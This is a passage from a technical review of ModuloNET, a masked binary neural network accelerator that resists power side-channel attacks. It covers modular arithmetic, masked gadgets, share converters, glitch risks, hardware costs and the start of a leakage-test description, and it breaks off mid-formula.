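ModuloNET treats the lower half of the range as positive numbers and the upper half as negative ones. Its activation function for a total z is

BIN(z) = −sgn(z − K/2)

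which gives +1 if z is below K/2 and −1 otherwise.

For example, suppose K = 16 and a neuron has inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4 with weights +1, −1, +1 and −1. The true total is 3 − 5 + 2 − 4 = −4. Modulo 16, the running total goes from 3 to 14, then 0, then 12. Since 12 is at least 8, the neuron outputs −1, which matches the sign of the true total.

The masked version gives the same answer. If the random shares are 9, 4, 15 and 6, the other shares are 10, 1, 3 and 14. The first set gives 9 − 4 + 15 − 6 = 14, and the second gives 10 − 1 + 3 − 14 = −2, which is also 14 modulo 16. The two totals add up to 28, which is 12 modulo 16. The actual circuit finds the activation without adding the two totals.

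If K is a power of two, the circuit reduces a number modulo K by dropping its high-order bits, and the top remaining bit shows whether the result is at least K/2. The unmasked activation function is then a single inverter on that bit, as in BoMaNet. Two's complement already represents negative numbers this way, so the unmasked circuit hardly changes. The important change is in the masked circuit, where the shares now wrap around too.

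### When wrapping loses nothing

The threshold gives the right activation as long as the true total is not too large. Let v be a neuron's true total, including its bias, and let z = v mod K. If

−K/2 ≤ v < K/2

then the wrapped value determines v exactly:

v = ((z + K/2) mod K) − K/2

This holds because z and v differ by a multiple of K, so z + K/2 and v + K/2 have the same remainder modulo K. By the condition, v + K/2 lies between 0 and K − 1, so it equals that remainder. Subtracting K/2 from the remainder therefore gives v.

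The activation is also correct. If v is between 0 and K/2 − 1, then z = v, which is below the threshold. If v is negative, then z = v + K, which is at or above it.

The formula can only produce values from −K/2 to K/2 − 1, so it gives the wrong answer for every total outside that range. With K = 16, a total of 9 comes out as −7, and the neuron outputs −1 instead of +1. Dubey and colleagues require K to be at least twice the largest absolute value, which is slightly too loose, because a total of exactly +K/2 would count as negative.

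Only the final total has to stay within the limits. If a neuron adds 6 and 5 and then subtracts 7, its running total reaches 11, which is too large for K = 16, but the final total of 4 is still correct. For the same reason, the totals of the individual shares can wrap around any number of times.

### Normalisation becomes part of the bias

ModuloNET avoids the problem with batch normalisation by removing the step from inference. During training, normalisation turns a neuron's total y into

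g(y) = γ(y − µ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where µ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's totals, γ and β are numbers that the network learns, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, all of these are fixed, so the formula simplifies to g(y) = ψy + φ, with ψ = γ/√(σ² + ε) and φ = β − ψµ.

The activation function's output depends only on whether ψy + φ is at least zero. If ψ is positive, this is equivalent to y + φ/ψ being at least zero. The owner can therefore add φ/ψ to the neuron's bias before loading the network onto the chip, and leave out the multiplication by ψ.

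Suppose a neuron has a bias of 3, and its normalisation is 0.5y − 7, where y is the weighted sum plus the bias. The result is at least zero when y is at least 14, so the weighted sum without the bias must be at least 11. A new bias of 3 − 14 = −11 has the same effect as the old bias and the normalisation together.

Dubey and colleagues round the new bias to the nearest integer so the circuit needs no fractions. Because the weighted sum is an integer, this rounding can change the neuron's output for at most one value of the sum. Always rounding down would never change the output.

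The method fails if ψ is negative, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. The researchers therefore keep γ from going below zero during training. This shouldn't limit what a neuron can compute, since reversing the signs of its weights and bias has the same effect as a negative γ.

The paper states its condition on K for the normalised value ψy + φ, but the chip wraps the total y + φ/ψ. If ψ is less than 1, the total has the larger absolute value, so a designer should check the condition against the total.

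A positive γ also helps with convolutional networks, which often use max pooling. Comparing wrapped numbers to find the largest would cause the same errors as in the output layer, so ModuloNET applies the activation function first and pools the resulting bits with an OR gate. This gives the right result because the largest number in a patch is at least zero exactly when at least one number in the patch is.

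### Finding the highest score

The output layer has no activation function, so it has to compare the wrapped scores. Wrapped scores below K/2 represent values of zero or more, so ModuloNET first searches for the highest of these. If it finds one, it outputs the corresponding digit. Otherwise all the scores are negative, and it chooses the digit with the highest wrapped score.

The table shows this for K = 16 and four possible digits, with two different images:

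| Digit | Image A, true score | Image A, wrapped | Image B, true score | Image B, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 15 | −1 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 11 |
| 2 | −6 | 10 | −6 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 13 |

For image A, an ordinary search for the maximum would choose digit 0, because its score of −1 has become 15. ModuloNET compares only the scores below 8, which are 5 and 3, and correctly chooses digit 1. For image B, no score is below 8, so the circuit compares all four scores and chooses digit 0. This is also correct, because adding K to every score doesn't change their order.

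A single search would also work if the circuit first inverted the top bit of every score. The inversion adds K/2 modulo K and restores the original order. The scores for image A become 7, 13, 2 and 11, so digit 1 has the highest score. With Boolean shares, inverting a bit takes one inverter on one share.

### How large K has to be

A larger K makes errors less likely, but each extra bit widens the adders and requires another random bit for every masked number. Dubey and colleagues measured the error rate on MNIST for different values of K, with the same K in every layer. They included half-steps between powers of two to show the trend, although the hardware uses only whole powers.

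| log₂ K | Limit on totals (K/2) | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4,096 | 35.86% |
| 13.5 | 5,793 | 5.49% |
| 14 | 8,192 | 1.50% |
| 14.5 | 11,585 | 1.25% |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1.23% |
| 16 | 32,768 | 1.23% |
| 17 | 65,536 | 1.24% |

They chose K = 2¹⁵ = 32,768, the smallest power of two with the lowest error.

The first layer needs the largest K because it adds up 8-bit pixels, which ModuloNET shifts to the range from −128 to 127. The hidden layers of the hardware design add up about 1,000 values of ±1, so they could use a much smaller K unless their biases were large. The design uses the same K throughout so that one circuit can process every layer.

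A rough calculation shows why the error falls so steeply. MNIST images are mostly black, so most of the shifted pixels are close to −128. If the weights were random, the sum of 784 such pixels would have a standard deviation of about 128 × √784, or 3,600. About a quarter of the sums would then exceed the limit for K = 2¹³, about 2% would exceed the limit for 2¹⁴, and about one in 200,000 would exceed the limit for 2¹⁵. Trained weights are not random, but the measured errors follow the same pattern.

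The choice of K therefore depends on the data. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback, because the owner can choose K from the training images but the device may later receive images that look different. An attacker could also choose an input that makes the totals wrap. This would produce a wrong answer but would not weaken the masking, because each share is uniformly random whatever the total is.

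An owner who wants a guarantee can choose K from the worst case instead. The sum of 784 shifted pixels can't exceed 784 × 128 = 100,352 in absolute value, so K = 2¹⁸ is enough if the bias is below about 30,000. That takes 18 bits, three more than the researchers used and two fewer than BoMaNet's 20-bit adder.

### Accuracy and cost

Changing the arithmetic reduced accuracy only slightly. For MNIST, Dubey and colleagues trained a network with four fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons. For CIFAR-10, they used six convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

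| | Ordinary BNN | ModuloNET | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.04% | 98.77% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.60% | 87.83% | 0.77 |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, accuracy fell by 0.88 percentage points.

Wrapping probably doesn't cause the accuracy loss on MNIST, because raising K above 2¹⁵ doesn't reduce the error further. Integer inputs, rounded biases or the limit on γ could each contribute. The paper also credits the ordinary BNN's accuracy figure to earlier work, so some of the difference may come from how the two networks were trained.

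These results come from software, and the networks are larger than the ones the researchers put on the FPGA. The fully connected hardware design has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The convolutional design has only one convolutional layer because the full network would not fit on the chip.

The masked ModuloNET circuit takes 5,635 LUTs and 5,009 flip-flops, about 43% and 34% fewer than BoMaNet, and an inference takes almost the same time. Masking triples the number of LUTs in ModuloNET, compared with a factor of 5.4 in BoMaNet. The researchers had expected a larger reduction because the additions need less hardware. But the activation function and the output layer still need Boolean masking, and the circuit has to convert between the two kinds of shares. It also uses more random bits than BoMaNet, 96 per clock cycle compared with 73.

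In *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* (2023), Dubey and Aysu reviewed all three designs and concluded that modular arithmetic is the most efficient way to mask a neural network. The comparison with BoMaNet supports this for circuits that add one number at a time. The group did not build a version of ModuloNET with an adder tree, so there is no equally direct comparison with MaskedNet.

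### Would it work for larger networks?

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small by current standards. Dubey and colleagues reply that both are standard tests in security research and that their method does not limit the size of the network. They expect on-chip memory for the weights to run out before the masked logic becomes too large.

The size of K is unlikely to be an obstacle. A neuron's largest possible total is proportional to its number of inputs, so doubling the inputs adds only one bit to K. A convolutional layer with 3 by 3 kernels and 512 binary input channels adds up 4,608 values of ±1 for each output, and the total fits within K = 2¹⁴ if the bias is small.

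The activation function is a more serious limitation. ModuloNET can leave out the multiplication by ψ only because the sign function's output doesn't depend on the size of its input. According to *BNN - BN = ?* (2021), the network ReActNet came within 3% of full-precision accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, partly by using more general activation functions. If an activation function outputs more than a sign, the scale matters again, and the circuit has to compute it another way.

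Modular arithmetic does work at that scale. *SecONNds* (2025) describes a system in which two computers jointly run an ImageNet network without either seeing all the data. Each holds one arithmetic share of every value, modulo a power of two. To apply ReLU, they find the value's sign by combining the top bits of their shares with the carry from the lower bits, which they compute using a secure comparison. A masked activation function needs the same calculation, but this system protects against a dishonest partner, not against power measurements.

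### Splitting numbers into remainders

Other researchers have changed a network's arithmetic to resist power analysis without using random shares. *Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* (Morshedzadeh, Hajimohammadali and Jahanian, 2025) uses a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, called moduli. No two moduli may share a factor greater than 1.

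With the moduli 3, 4 and 5, for example, 23 becomes (2, 3, 3) and 14 becomes (2, 2, 4). Adding each pair of remainders under its own modulus gives (1, 1, 2), which represents 37. The three remainders uniquely identify every number from 0 to 59. Multiplication works the same way, and since no carry passes from one remainder to another, three small circuits can work in parallel. Engineers have mostly used such systems to save time and energy.

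Morshedzadeh and colleagues chose the moduli 1,023, 1,024 and 1,025, which cover about a billion values. They used them for the first convolutional layer of LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits, on an FPGA. A converter then turns the results back into ordinary binary numbers for the other layers. The researchers attacked the circuit at different points:

| Target of the attack | Traces needed |
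|---|---|
| Ordinary binary circuit | 20,000 |
| Residue circuit, after conversion back to binary | 40,000 |
| Remainder modulo 1,024 | 60,000 |
| Remainder modulo 1,023 or 1,025 | No success with 150,000 |

The network's accuracy on MNIST did not change. The complete circuit, with its converter, used 53% more LUTs and 34% more flip-flops than the binary one.

That is a much smaller increase than masking causes, but the protection is also much weaker. An attacker can choose the easiest target, so the circuit as a whole is only twice as hard to attack as before. The remainders contain no random numbers, so an attacker who knows the input and guesses the weight can predict them exactly. The design makes the signal smaller, but an attacker can make up for that by collecting more traces.

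The remainder modulo 1,024 is the lowest ten bits of the number, which may be why it was easier to attack than the other two. But it depends only on the lowest ten bits of the weight, so an attack on it alone would leave 64 candidates for a 16-bit weight.

Morshedzadeh and colleagues also compared groups of traces with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ, and found no significant leak in the residue circuit. But their own attack succeeded with 40,000 traces, so the circuit does leak, and the 20,000 traces used in the test were too few to show it.

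A designer could combine the two ideas by splitting each remainder into random shares, since arithmetic masking works with any modulus. The activation function would be difficult to mask, because the sign of a number depends on all of its remainders. With a single modulus that is a power of two, the top bit gives the sign.

*Defending Side Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel Level Parallelization* (2025) describes another redesign, which changes how the hardware schedules the work. The defence depends on how much the simultaneous operations obscure each other, as with the parallel multipliers that Brosch and colleagues tested. Attacks on this design had an average success rate of about 24% for LeNet-5 and less than 4.5% for two larger networks, VGG-16 and MobileNet.

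## Which gadgets protect each step of inference, and what is proved about them?

ModuloNET's masked circuit uses arithmetic shares to add numbers and Boolean shares for almost everything else. Modular arithmetic lets it mask the additions with little overhead, but it still has to find the sign of each neuron's total and compare the output layer's scores. Dubey and colleagues built a gadget for each of these steps, and two converters that turn one kind of share into the other. They proved that most of the gadgets are secure even if signals glitch, but their proofs for the converters assume no glitches, and they gave no proof for the circuit that first applies the weights.

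### From a pixel to two totals

On each clock cycle, the circuit reads one pixel p, extends it to 15 bits and draws a fresh 15-bit random number r. It forms the shares p − r and r, both modulo K = 32,768. Multiplexers, which are circuits that pick one of two inputs, pass on both shares unchanged if the weight is +1 and negated if it is −1. Two accumulators then add up the two sets of shares in parallel:

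A = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − rᵢ) + bias mod K

B = Σ wᵢrᵢ mod K

The accumulators are ordinary adders that never exchange data. Each pixel has its own rᵢ, so the numbers entering the first accumulator are uniformly random and independent of each other, whatever the network's weights. Anything an attacker can read inside that accumulator depends only on those numbers and the bias, so it reveals nothing about the weights. The same is true of the second accumulator.

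Dubey and colleagues masked the pixels instead of the weights, even though the attacker already knows the pixels. They chose this because the main operation is addition, and Boolean masks on the one-bit weights would have made it less efficient. Masking the pixels is enough to stop DPA, since an attacker who doesn't know p − r can't predict what the registers will hold.

### Finding the top bit without adding

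A neuron outputs +1 if A + B mod K is below K/2, which means that the top bit of the 15-bit sum is 0. Numbering the bits from 0, that bit is

top bit = A₁₄ ⊕ B₁₄ ⊕ c

where c is the carry into the top position. The circuit doesn't need the other 14 bits of the sum, so Dubey and colleagues kept only the parts of a Kogge–Stone adder that contribute to c.

A and B are the two shares of the neuron's total, so even one ordinary AND gate that takes a bit from each would combine the shares. The gadget therefore first splits every bit of A and B into two Boolean shares, using 30 fresh random bits. For each position, it then computes a generate bit (whether the position produces a carry) and a propagate bit (whether it passes one on). It merges these bits as in any Kogge–Stone adder until one group covers every position below the top bit.

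Each AND is a DOM gate with an output register and its own fresh random bit. The circuit computes each XOR share by share.

Here is the whole calculation for K = 16, with the totals A = 11 (1011) and B = 13 (1101). Their sum is 24, which wraps to 8. This represents −8, so the neuron should output −1. Suppose the bits of A, from lowest to highest, have the shares (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and those of B have (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1).

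| Signal | Formula | Value | Random bit | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ | A₀B₀ | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| g₁ | A₁B₁ | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| g₂ | A₂B₂ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| p₁ | A₁ ⊕ B₁ | 1 | none | 1, 0 |
| p₂ | A₂ ⊕ B₂ | 1 | none | 1, 0 |
| G₂₁ | g₂ ⊕ p₂g₁ | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| P₂₁ | p₂p₁ | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| c | G₂₁ ⊕ P₂₁g₀ | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Top bit | A₃ ⊕ B₃ ⊕ c | 1 | none | 0, 1 |

In the first row, the DOM gate computes 0·1 ⊕ [0·0 ⊕ 1] = 1 for one share and 1·0 ⊕ [1·1 ⊕ 1] = 0 for the other. The lowest position generates a carry, and the next two pass it on to the top. The circuit inverts one share of the top bit and stores the result, (1, 1), which represents the bit 0 and the activation −1. No wire carries the unmasked total or its unmasked top bit.

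This small tree has six AND gates in three levels. The 15-bit tree, built by the same rules, needs 37 AND gates in five levels, 14 of them for the generate bits and 23 for merging.

### Back to arithmetic shares

The next layer adds up activations, so it needs them as 15-bit arithmetic shares. Let u and v be the Boolean shares of one activation. The converter puts the same 14 fresh random bits in front of each, which gives two 15-bit words, Y (ending in u) and Z (ending in v). The random bits cancel in Y ⊕ Z, so Y and Z are Boolean shares of the number 0 or 1.

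The converter keeps Z as one arithmetic share. The other must be

a = (Y ⊕ Z) − Z mod K

but the circuit can't compute Y ⊕ Z, which is the activation itself. It works out the subtraction one bit at a time instead, using a method from Golic (2007), in *Techniques for Random Masking in Hardware*:

a₀ = Y₀

aᵢ = Yᵢ ⊕ (Zᵢ₋₁ if Yᵢ₋₁ = 1, otherwise aᵢ₋₁)

The part in brackets is the borrow from the position below. With K = 16, suppose an activation of 1 has shares u = 0 and v = 1, and the random bits are 101. Then Y = 1010 and Z = 1011, and the formula gives a = 0110. The arithmetic shares are 6 and 11, which add to 17, or 1 modulo 16.

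The ModuloNET paper prints a slightly different formula here, which performs the opposite conversion. For the inputs 3 and 1, that formula gives (3 + 1) ⊕ 1 = 5 instead of the correct (3 ⊕ 1) − 1 = 1.

The converted shares represent 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1. To correct for this, the circuit computes 2 × count − N when it adds the bias, where count is the number of 1s and N is the number of inputs.

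### Choosing the digit

The output layer produces ten scores, each in two arithmetic shares, y and z. A second converter turns them into Boolean shares. It keeps z and computes q = (y + z) ⊕ z with the printed formula:

q₀ = y₀

qᵢ = yᵢ ⊕ (zᵢ₋₁ if qᵢ₋₁ = 1, otherwise yᵢ₋₁)

This step needs no fresh random bits because the arithmetic shares are already random 15-bit numbers. The circuit stores the results in block RAM and goes through them twice, first to find the highest non-negative score and then the highest wrapped score.

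On the first pass, a thresholder replaces negative scores with 0 by ANDing each of the lower 14 bits with the inverse of the top bit. The top bit of the result is always 0, so the circuit represents it as two equal random shares.

A comparator then checks whether the new score s is greater than the highest score so far, m. The greater number is the one with a 1 in the highest position where the two differ. Let Eᵢ be 1 if sᵢ = 1 and mᵢ = 0, and let Pᵢ be 1 if sᵢ and mᵢ are equal. Then s is greater than m exactly when

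E₁₄ OR P₁₄E₁₃ OR P₁₄P₁₃E₁₂ OR …

equals 1. A tree of DOM gates computes the longer products in parallel. At most one of the terms can be 1, so a designer could replace the ORs with XORs, which need no random bits.

Finally, a masked multiplexer uses the result to keep or update the stored score and digit. Dubey and colleagues build it from three DOM gates per bit. One AND gate would be enough, because a ⊕ s(a ⊕ b) equals a when s is 0 and b when s is 1. The circuit outputs the digit as two Boolean shares.

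### Convolution and max pooling

The convolutional version of ModuloNET takes 256 pixels as input and has one convolutional layer, one max-pooling layer, two fully connected layers and an output layer. A convolution is also a weighted sum, so the design reuses the two accumulators and the masked activation. Only the order in which the circuit reads the pixels differs, and that order doesn't depend on any secret, so the control logic needs no masks.

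Max pooling on activations of ±1 is an OR. A masked circuit can build it from one DOM AND gate by inverting both inputs and the output. The activations are already in Boolean shares, so this step needs no conversion. The circuit reads the activations in a patch one at a time and ORs each into a register that starts at 0.

An ordinary OR gate could take a new activation every cycle, but the DOM gate takes an extra cycle, which would halve the speed. Dubey and colleagues avoided this as they had in BoMaNet, by interleaving independent work, so the gate works on the next patch while the previous patch's result is pending. BoMaNet had to store 101 partial sums to interleave its work, but max pooling needs only one extra register.

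### How much the proofs cover

All the proofs concern an attacker with one probe, but they make different assumptions about what that probe can read.

| Gadget | Fresh random bits | Security shown against one probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and convolution | 15 per pixel | With glitches (sketch) |
| Activation | 30, plus one per AND gate | With glitches (sketch) |
| Thresholder, comparator, multiplexer, max pooling | One per AND gate | With glitches, from known results on DOM gates |
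| Boolean to arithmetic | 14 | Without glitches only (sketch) |
| Arithmetic to Boolean | None | Without glitches only |
| Circuit that applies the weight to the shares | None of its own | None; assumed out of reach |

The activation proof covers each type of wire in turn. A probe where the circuit creates the Boolean shares reveals one bit of A or B and the random bit that masks it. This is harmless because neither A nor B alone gives any information about the total. A probe on a propagate bit reveals shares with the same index. The DOM gates are secure by themselves, and their output registers stop a probe in one level from reaching the previous level. Every level has the same structure, so the argument extends to the whole tree.

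The argument, which the paper calls a sketch, looks sound but omits details such as a full list of what each probe reveals. Dubey and colleagues mention that automatic checkers such as SILVER could be used, but they don't report running one on their gadgets.

For the comparator and the multiplexer, the paper relies on Faust and colleagues' result that DOM gates with output registers are secure and safe to connect. That result requires every gate to have fresh randomness and independent inputs, but the paper doesn't check that the connections meet these conditions. It gives the comparator a 15-bit random mask, although the comparator's first level alone has 15 AND gates. The mask is long enough only if the PRNG supplies new bits every cycle and the later levels use them. Two DOM gates that share a random bit can leak when their outputs are combined.

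Dubey and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't probe the circuit that applies the weights to the shares of the pixel. This assumption is harder to accept. The weight is unmasked in that circuit, so a probe on its wire would read it, and no proof in a probing model could rule that out. Dubey and colleagues point out that Ishai and colleagues made the same kind of assumption, but Ishai and colleagues applied it to the circuits that split the inputs and recombine the outputs. In ModuloNET, the exempt circuit handles a secret weight on nearly every clock cycle, about 2.9 million times per image. The paper states the assumption for the first layer, but the later layers need it too, since their weights also reach the accumulators already multiplied by the activations. Dubey and colleagues consider the unmasked weights a problem only if the attacker can first build a profile of the device.

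### What a glitch could reveal in the converters

Dubey and colleagues claim only plain probing security for the two converters. A stronger claim would fail at the first multiplexer in the Boolean-to-arithmetic converter. The following analysis shows this from the published equations and is not a published attack.

The multiplexer produces a₁. When Y₀ is 0, a₀ is 0 too, so the formula simplifies to

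a₁ = Y₁ ⊕ Y₀Z₀ = r₁ ⊕ uv

where r₁ is the lowest of the 14 random bits. A plain probe reads only a₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability because of r₁. A glitch-extended probe on the same wire also reveals everything that enters the multiplexer from the last registers:

- Y₁, which is r₁
- Y₀, which is u
- Y₁ ⊕ Z₀, which is r₁ ⊕ v

The attacker XORs the first and third values to get v, then XORs v with u to get the activation. Moving the registers doesn't help. If there is no register between the XOR gate and the multiplexer, the attacker reads v directly.

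A real chip could leak in this way if r₁ arrived late. Suppose its wires still carry a 0 when u and v reach the multiplexer. The output is then briefly uv. When the activation bit is 1, the shares differ, so uv is always 0, but when the bit is 0, uv is 1 half the time. The average power draw would therefore depend on the activation. Recovering the weights would still take some work, since an activation depends on all of a neuron's weights at once, but an attacker who chose the images could change a few pixels at a time and watch for the activation to flip.

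The first multiplexer in the arithmetic-to-Boolean converter has the same structure, so a glitch-extended probe there reveals the lowest bit of a score. If the only registers are those between the stages, a probe on a later multiplexer i also reveals a bit of the score, because it exposes both of that bit's Boolean shares, qᵢ₋₁ and zᵢ₋₁.

The weaker claim holds for this converter, although the proof mistakenly treats all the bits of y and z as Boolean shares of the score's bits, which is true only of the lowest bit. The claim still holds because each bit of z is random and independent of the bits below it, which makes every intermediate wire random too.

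Whether these glitches occur, and how strong they are, depends on the wiring. Dubey and colleagues measured both converters and found no leak, but glitches are a risk in another converter. *Formal Verification of Arithmetic Masking in Hardware and Software*, by Gigerl, Primas and Mangard, examined a 16-bit arithmetic-to-Boolean converter based on a design by Jean-Sébastien Coron and colleagues, which adds the shares with a Boolean-masked adder. Gigerl and colleagues built it without internal registers, so it finished in one cycle. Their tool works out which shares each gate's output can depend on. It never misses a leak but can raise false alarms. It took 11 seconds to confirm that the converter was secure without glitches, and one second to find a problem when glitches were included.

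When Gigerl and colleagues ran the converter on an FPGA, a statistical test on 400,000 power traces also found a clear first-order leak. They traced it to random bits that could arrive too late, both where the circuit first refreshes the shares and inside its AND gates. After they added registers in both places, the converter passed the tool's check with glitches taken into account and showed no leak in 400,000 traces, but it took 34 cycles instead of one.

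This result shows that a proof that ignores glitches is a poor guide to how a converter behaves on a chip. It doesn't establish that ModuloNET's converters leak, because they use a different method and already have registers between their stages.

### Replacing the converters

Dubey and colleagues note that a designer could swap in glitch-resistant converters from other work. The Boolean-to-arithmetic converter must produce a new result on nearly every cycle after the first layer, about 2.1 million times per image. The arithmetic-to-Boolean converter can be slow because it runs only ten times per image, once for each digit.

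For the busy direction, Rezaei Shahmirzadi and Hutter, in *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware*, present a converter that takes one cycle. It builds on an observation that Louis Goubin published in 2001. For a fixed number m, the function

F(b) = (m ⊕ b) + b

satisfies F(b ⊕ c) = F(b) ⊕ F(c) ⊕ m. If m is the masked value x ⊕ r, then F(r) = x + r, which is x with an arithmetic mask. The circuit can't compute F(r) directly without exposing x, so it splits r into a fresh random number γ and r ⊕ γ and computes F for each:

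x + r = F(γ) ⊕ F(r ⊕ γ) ⊕ m

For example, with K = 16, let x = 1, r = 11 and γ = 6. Then m = 10, F(6) = 2 and F(13) = 4. XORing 2, 4 and 10 gives 12, which is 1 + 11.

In software, this takes seven instructions. In hardware, doing it in one cycle would leak, because glitches could combine all the shares. Rezaei Shahmirzadi and Hutter rearranged the calculation so that it depends on x in only one place and needs one layer of registers. They proved that the gadget satisfies PINI with glitches, so designers can connect it freely to other PINI gadgets, and confirmed the proof with SILVER.

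Their comparison with earlier designs gives an idea of what a replacement would cost:

| First-order design | Width (bits) | Cycles | LUTs | Flip-flops | Random bits per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-cycle converter | 32 | 1 | 188 | 126 | 32 |
| Two-way converter | 13 | 10 | 1,638 | 2,874 | 283 |
| Masked ripple-carry adder | 32 | 32 | 227 | 223 | 4 |
| Masked Kogge–Stone adder | 32 | 6 | 937 | 1,330 | 31 |

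Even at 32 bits, the one-cycle converter would occupy about 3% of masked ModuloNET's area, and a 15-bit version should be smaller. The 15-bit version would need 15 random bits per conversion, one more than the present converter. Its random number γ would also hide the padding, so the circuit could fill the upper 14 bits of both shares with zeros.

*Mask Conversions for d+1 shares in Hardware with Application to Lattice-based PQC*, by Norga, D'Anvers and colleagues, presents the two-way converter, proves it secure in the presence of glitches and tests it with 100 million traces. The converter was designed for lattice-based post-quantum cryptography, which mixes modular arithmetic with Boolean logic much as ModuloNET does. It would replace both of ModuloNET's converters, but would add as much as 29% to the LUTs and 57% to the flip-flops, and it alone needs nearly three times as many random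 bits as the whole network.

Norga and colleagues had already reduced those overheads considerably. They masked the circuit by hand instead of assembling it from freely connectable gadgets, whose overhead they consider too high for an operation as complex as conversion. Rezaei Shahmirzadi and Hutter achieved both a small circuit and a composable proof, but only for Boolean-to-arithmetic conversion.

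A slow masked adder would be enough for conversions in the other direction, because ten of them with Gigerl and colleagues' repaired circuit would take 340 cycles, about 0.01% of an inference. The masked ripple-carry adder in the table is also small and needs few random bits, but it uses three shares, so the circuit would first have to split each score again.

Assael and Elbaz-Vincent offer the strongest proof for such an adder, because it covers transitions between register values as well as glitches. Their adder can add or subtract, modulo a power of two or any other number, and a designer can use it to convert in both directions. They chose a ripple-carry structure because masked parallel adders are fast but large, and reusing gates to make a parallel adder smaller would require gadgets that use more resources. They synthesised their design for a custom chip, so its size in LUTs is unknown.

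ModuloNET might not need the second converter. Dubey and colleagues suggest looking for a way to compare scores in arithmetic shares, and MaskedNet already contains one. The circuit could subtract the shares of one score from the matching shares of another and feed the two results into the masked activation gadget, which would find the sign of the difference between the scores. This works if the scores differ by less than K/2 = 16,384. Each output neuron adds 1,024 values of ±1, so the condition holds unless the biases are very large. The circuit could compare the scores of all 45 pairs of digits this way and use the results, which are already in Boolean shares, to pick the digit with the highest score.

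### Area and random bits

Dubey and colleagues compare ModuloNET with BoMaNet and with unprotected circuits:

| Design | LUTs | Flip-flops | Cycles | Random bits per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, fully connected | 1,833 | 1,125 | 2,913,294 | 0 |
| BoMaNet | 9,833 | 7,624 | 2,938,286 | 73 |
| ModuloNET, fully connected | 5,635 | 5,009 | 2,914,134 | 96 |
| Unprotected, convolutional | 3,517 | 1,223 | 160,986 | 0 |
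| ModuloNET, convolutional | 6,583 | 5,070 | 161,847 | 96 |

ModuloNET uses 43% fewer LUTs and 34% fewer flip-flops than BoMaNet, though the paper's introduction swaps the two figures. Masking adds only 840 cycles to the fully connected network.

Masking multiplies the number of LUTs by 1.9 in the convolutional network and by 3.1 in the fully connected one. The two networks use mostly the same masked gadgets, but the unprotected convolutional circuit is larger because it needs extra logic to find the right pixels.

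The factor of 3.1 may not be exact. The unprotected circuit in the first row has an identical area to the one in the BoMaNet paper, although ModuloNET uses 15-bit totals instead of 20-bit ones and has more neurons per layer. Dubey and colleagues may have reused the BoMaNet figures.

Modular arithmetic cut the overhead factor of masking from 5.4 to 3 for LUTs, a 1.8-fold reduction, and from 6.8 to 4.5 for flip-flops, a 1.5-fold reduction. A threefold reduction had been expected, based on the adder alone.

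ModuloNET uses an ordinary adder that finishes in one cycle, so it needs neither BoMaNet's masked adder nor the logic that handled 101 unfinished totals. By BoMaNet's figures, the adder took about 900 LUTs and the logic about 5,500, so most of the saving comes from the new adder's speed rather than its size. Removing both should have saved about 6,400 LUTs, but the design shrank by only 4,200. As a rough estimate, the share converters, Boolean-masked gadgets and additional PRNGs must therefore take up 2,200.

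ModuloNET's higher demand for random bits is also less of a burden because the output layer runs after the others have finished and can use the same supply. The paper doesn't break down the 96 bits, but the main gadgets' requirements add up to exactly that number: 15 to mask a pixel, 14 to pad an activation, 30 to split the bits of the two totals and 37 for the AND gates in the carry tree.

The circuit does not need all 96 bits on every cycle. It masks pixels only in the first layer, pads activations only in the later ones, and runs the carry tree once per neuron, about every thousand cycles. By this count, one image uses about 42 million random bits, while the PRNG produces 280 million. A designer could collect the 67 bits for the carry tree gradually while the accumulators run, which would take some extra storage but allow a much smaller PRNG.

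## Do the masked designs hold up when measured on real hardware?

A security proof applies to the circuit as designed, but the circuit on the chip may differ slightly. The synthesis tool that turns the design into LUTs and wires also simplifies the logic. For example, if a masked AND gate contains a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁, the tool can save a gate by computing a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) instead. The result is the same, but one wire now carries the unmasked b. Dubey and colleagues guarded against such changes in BoMaNet by marking the masked parts with the DONT_TOUCH attribute and turning off the options that combine LUTs and reorder registers. They also used DONT_TOUCH in ModuloNET.

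Even if the tool changes nothing, coupling between neighbouring wires can cause leaks that most proofs do not cover. Dubey and colleagues cite experiments by De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi in which coupling made masked circuits on an FPGA vulnerable at high temperature, voltage or clock frequency. Levi and colleagues then showed that an attacker can amplify the coupling from outside the chip.

ModuloNET's proofs also have gaps. Those for the converters ignore glitches, and the circuit that applies the weights has no proof. Automatic checkers can't fill these gaps by analysing the whole network, because no tool can yet verify even a complete cipher. VERISICC's *Evaluation Report*, which examines formally proved masked circuits on a real chip, describes the models behind such proofs as generic and idealistic. Measurements have already found a weakness in one gadget, the compact full adder whose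 Trichina gates each fit into a single LUT.

### How the leakage test works

A failed attack shows only that one particular attack failed. Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) asks a broader question, whether the chip's average power draw depends on its input at all. The tester needs no power model and no guesses about the weights:

1. Choose one input and record many traces while the chip processes it.
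2. Record another set of traces with a new random input each time.
3. At every sample point, compare the average power of the two sets using Welch's t-test.
4. Flag every sample where the result is above +4.5 or below −4.5.

If the two sets have averages x̄ and ȳ, variances s_x² and s_y², and n_x and n_y traces, the t-score is

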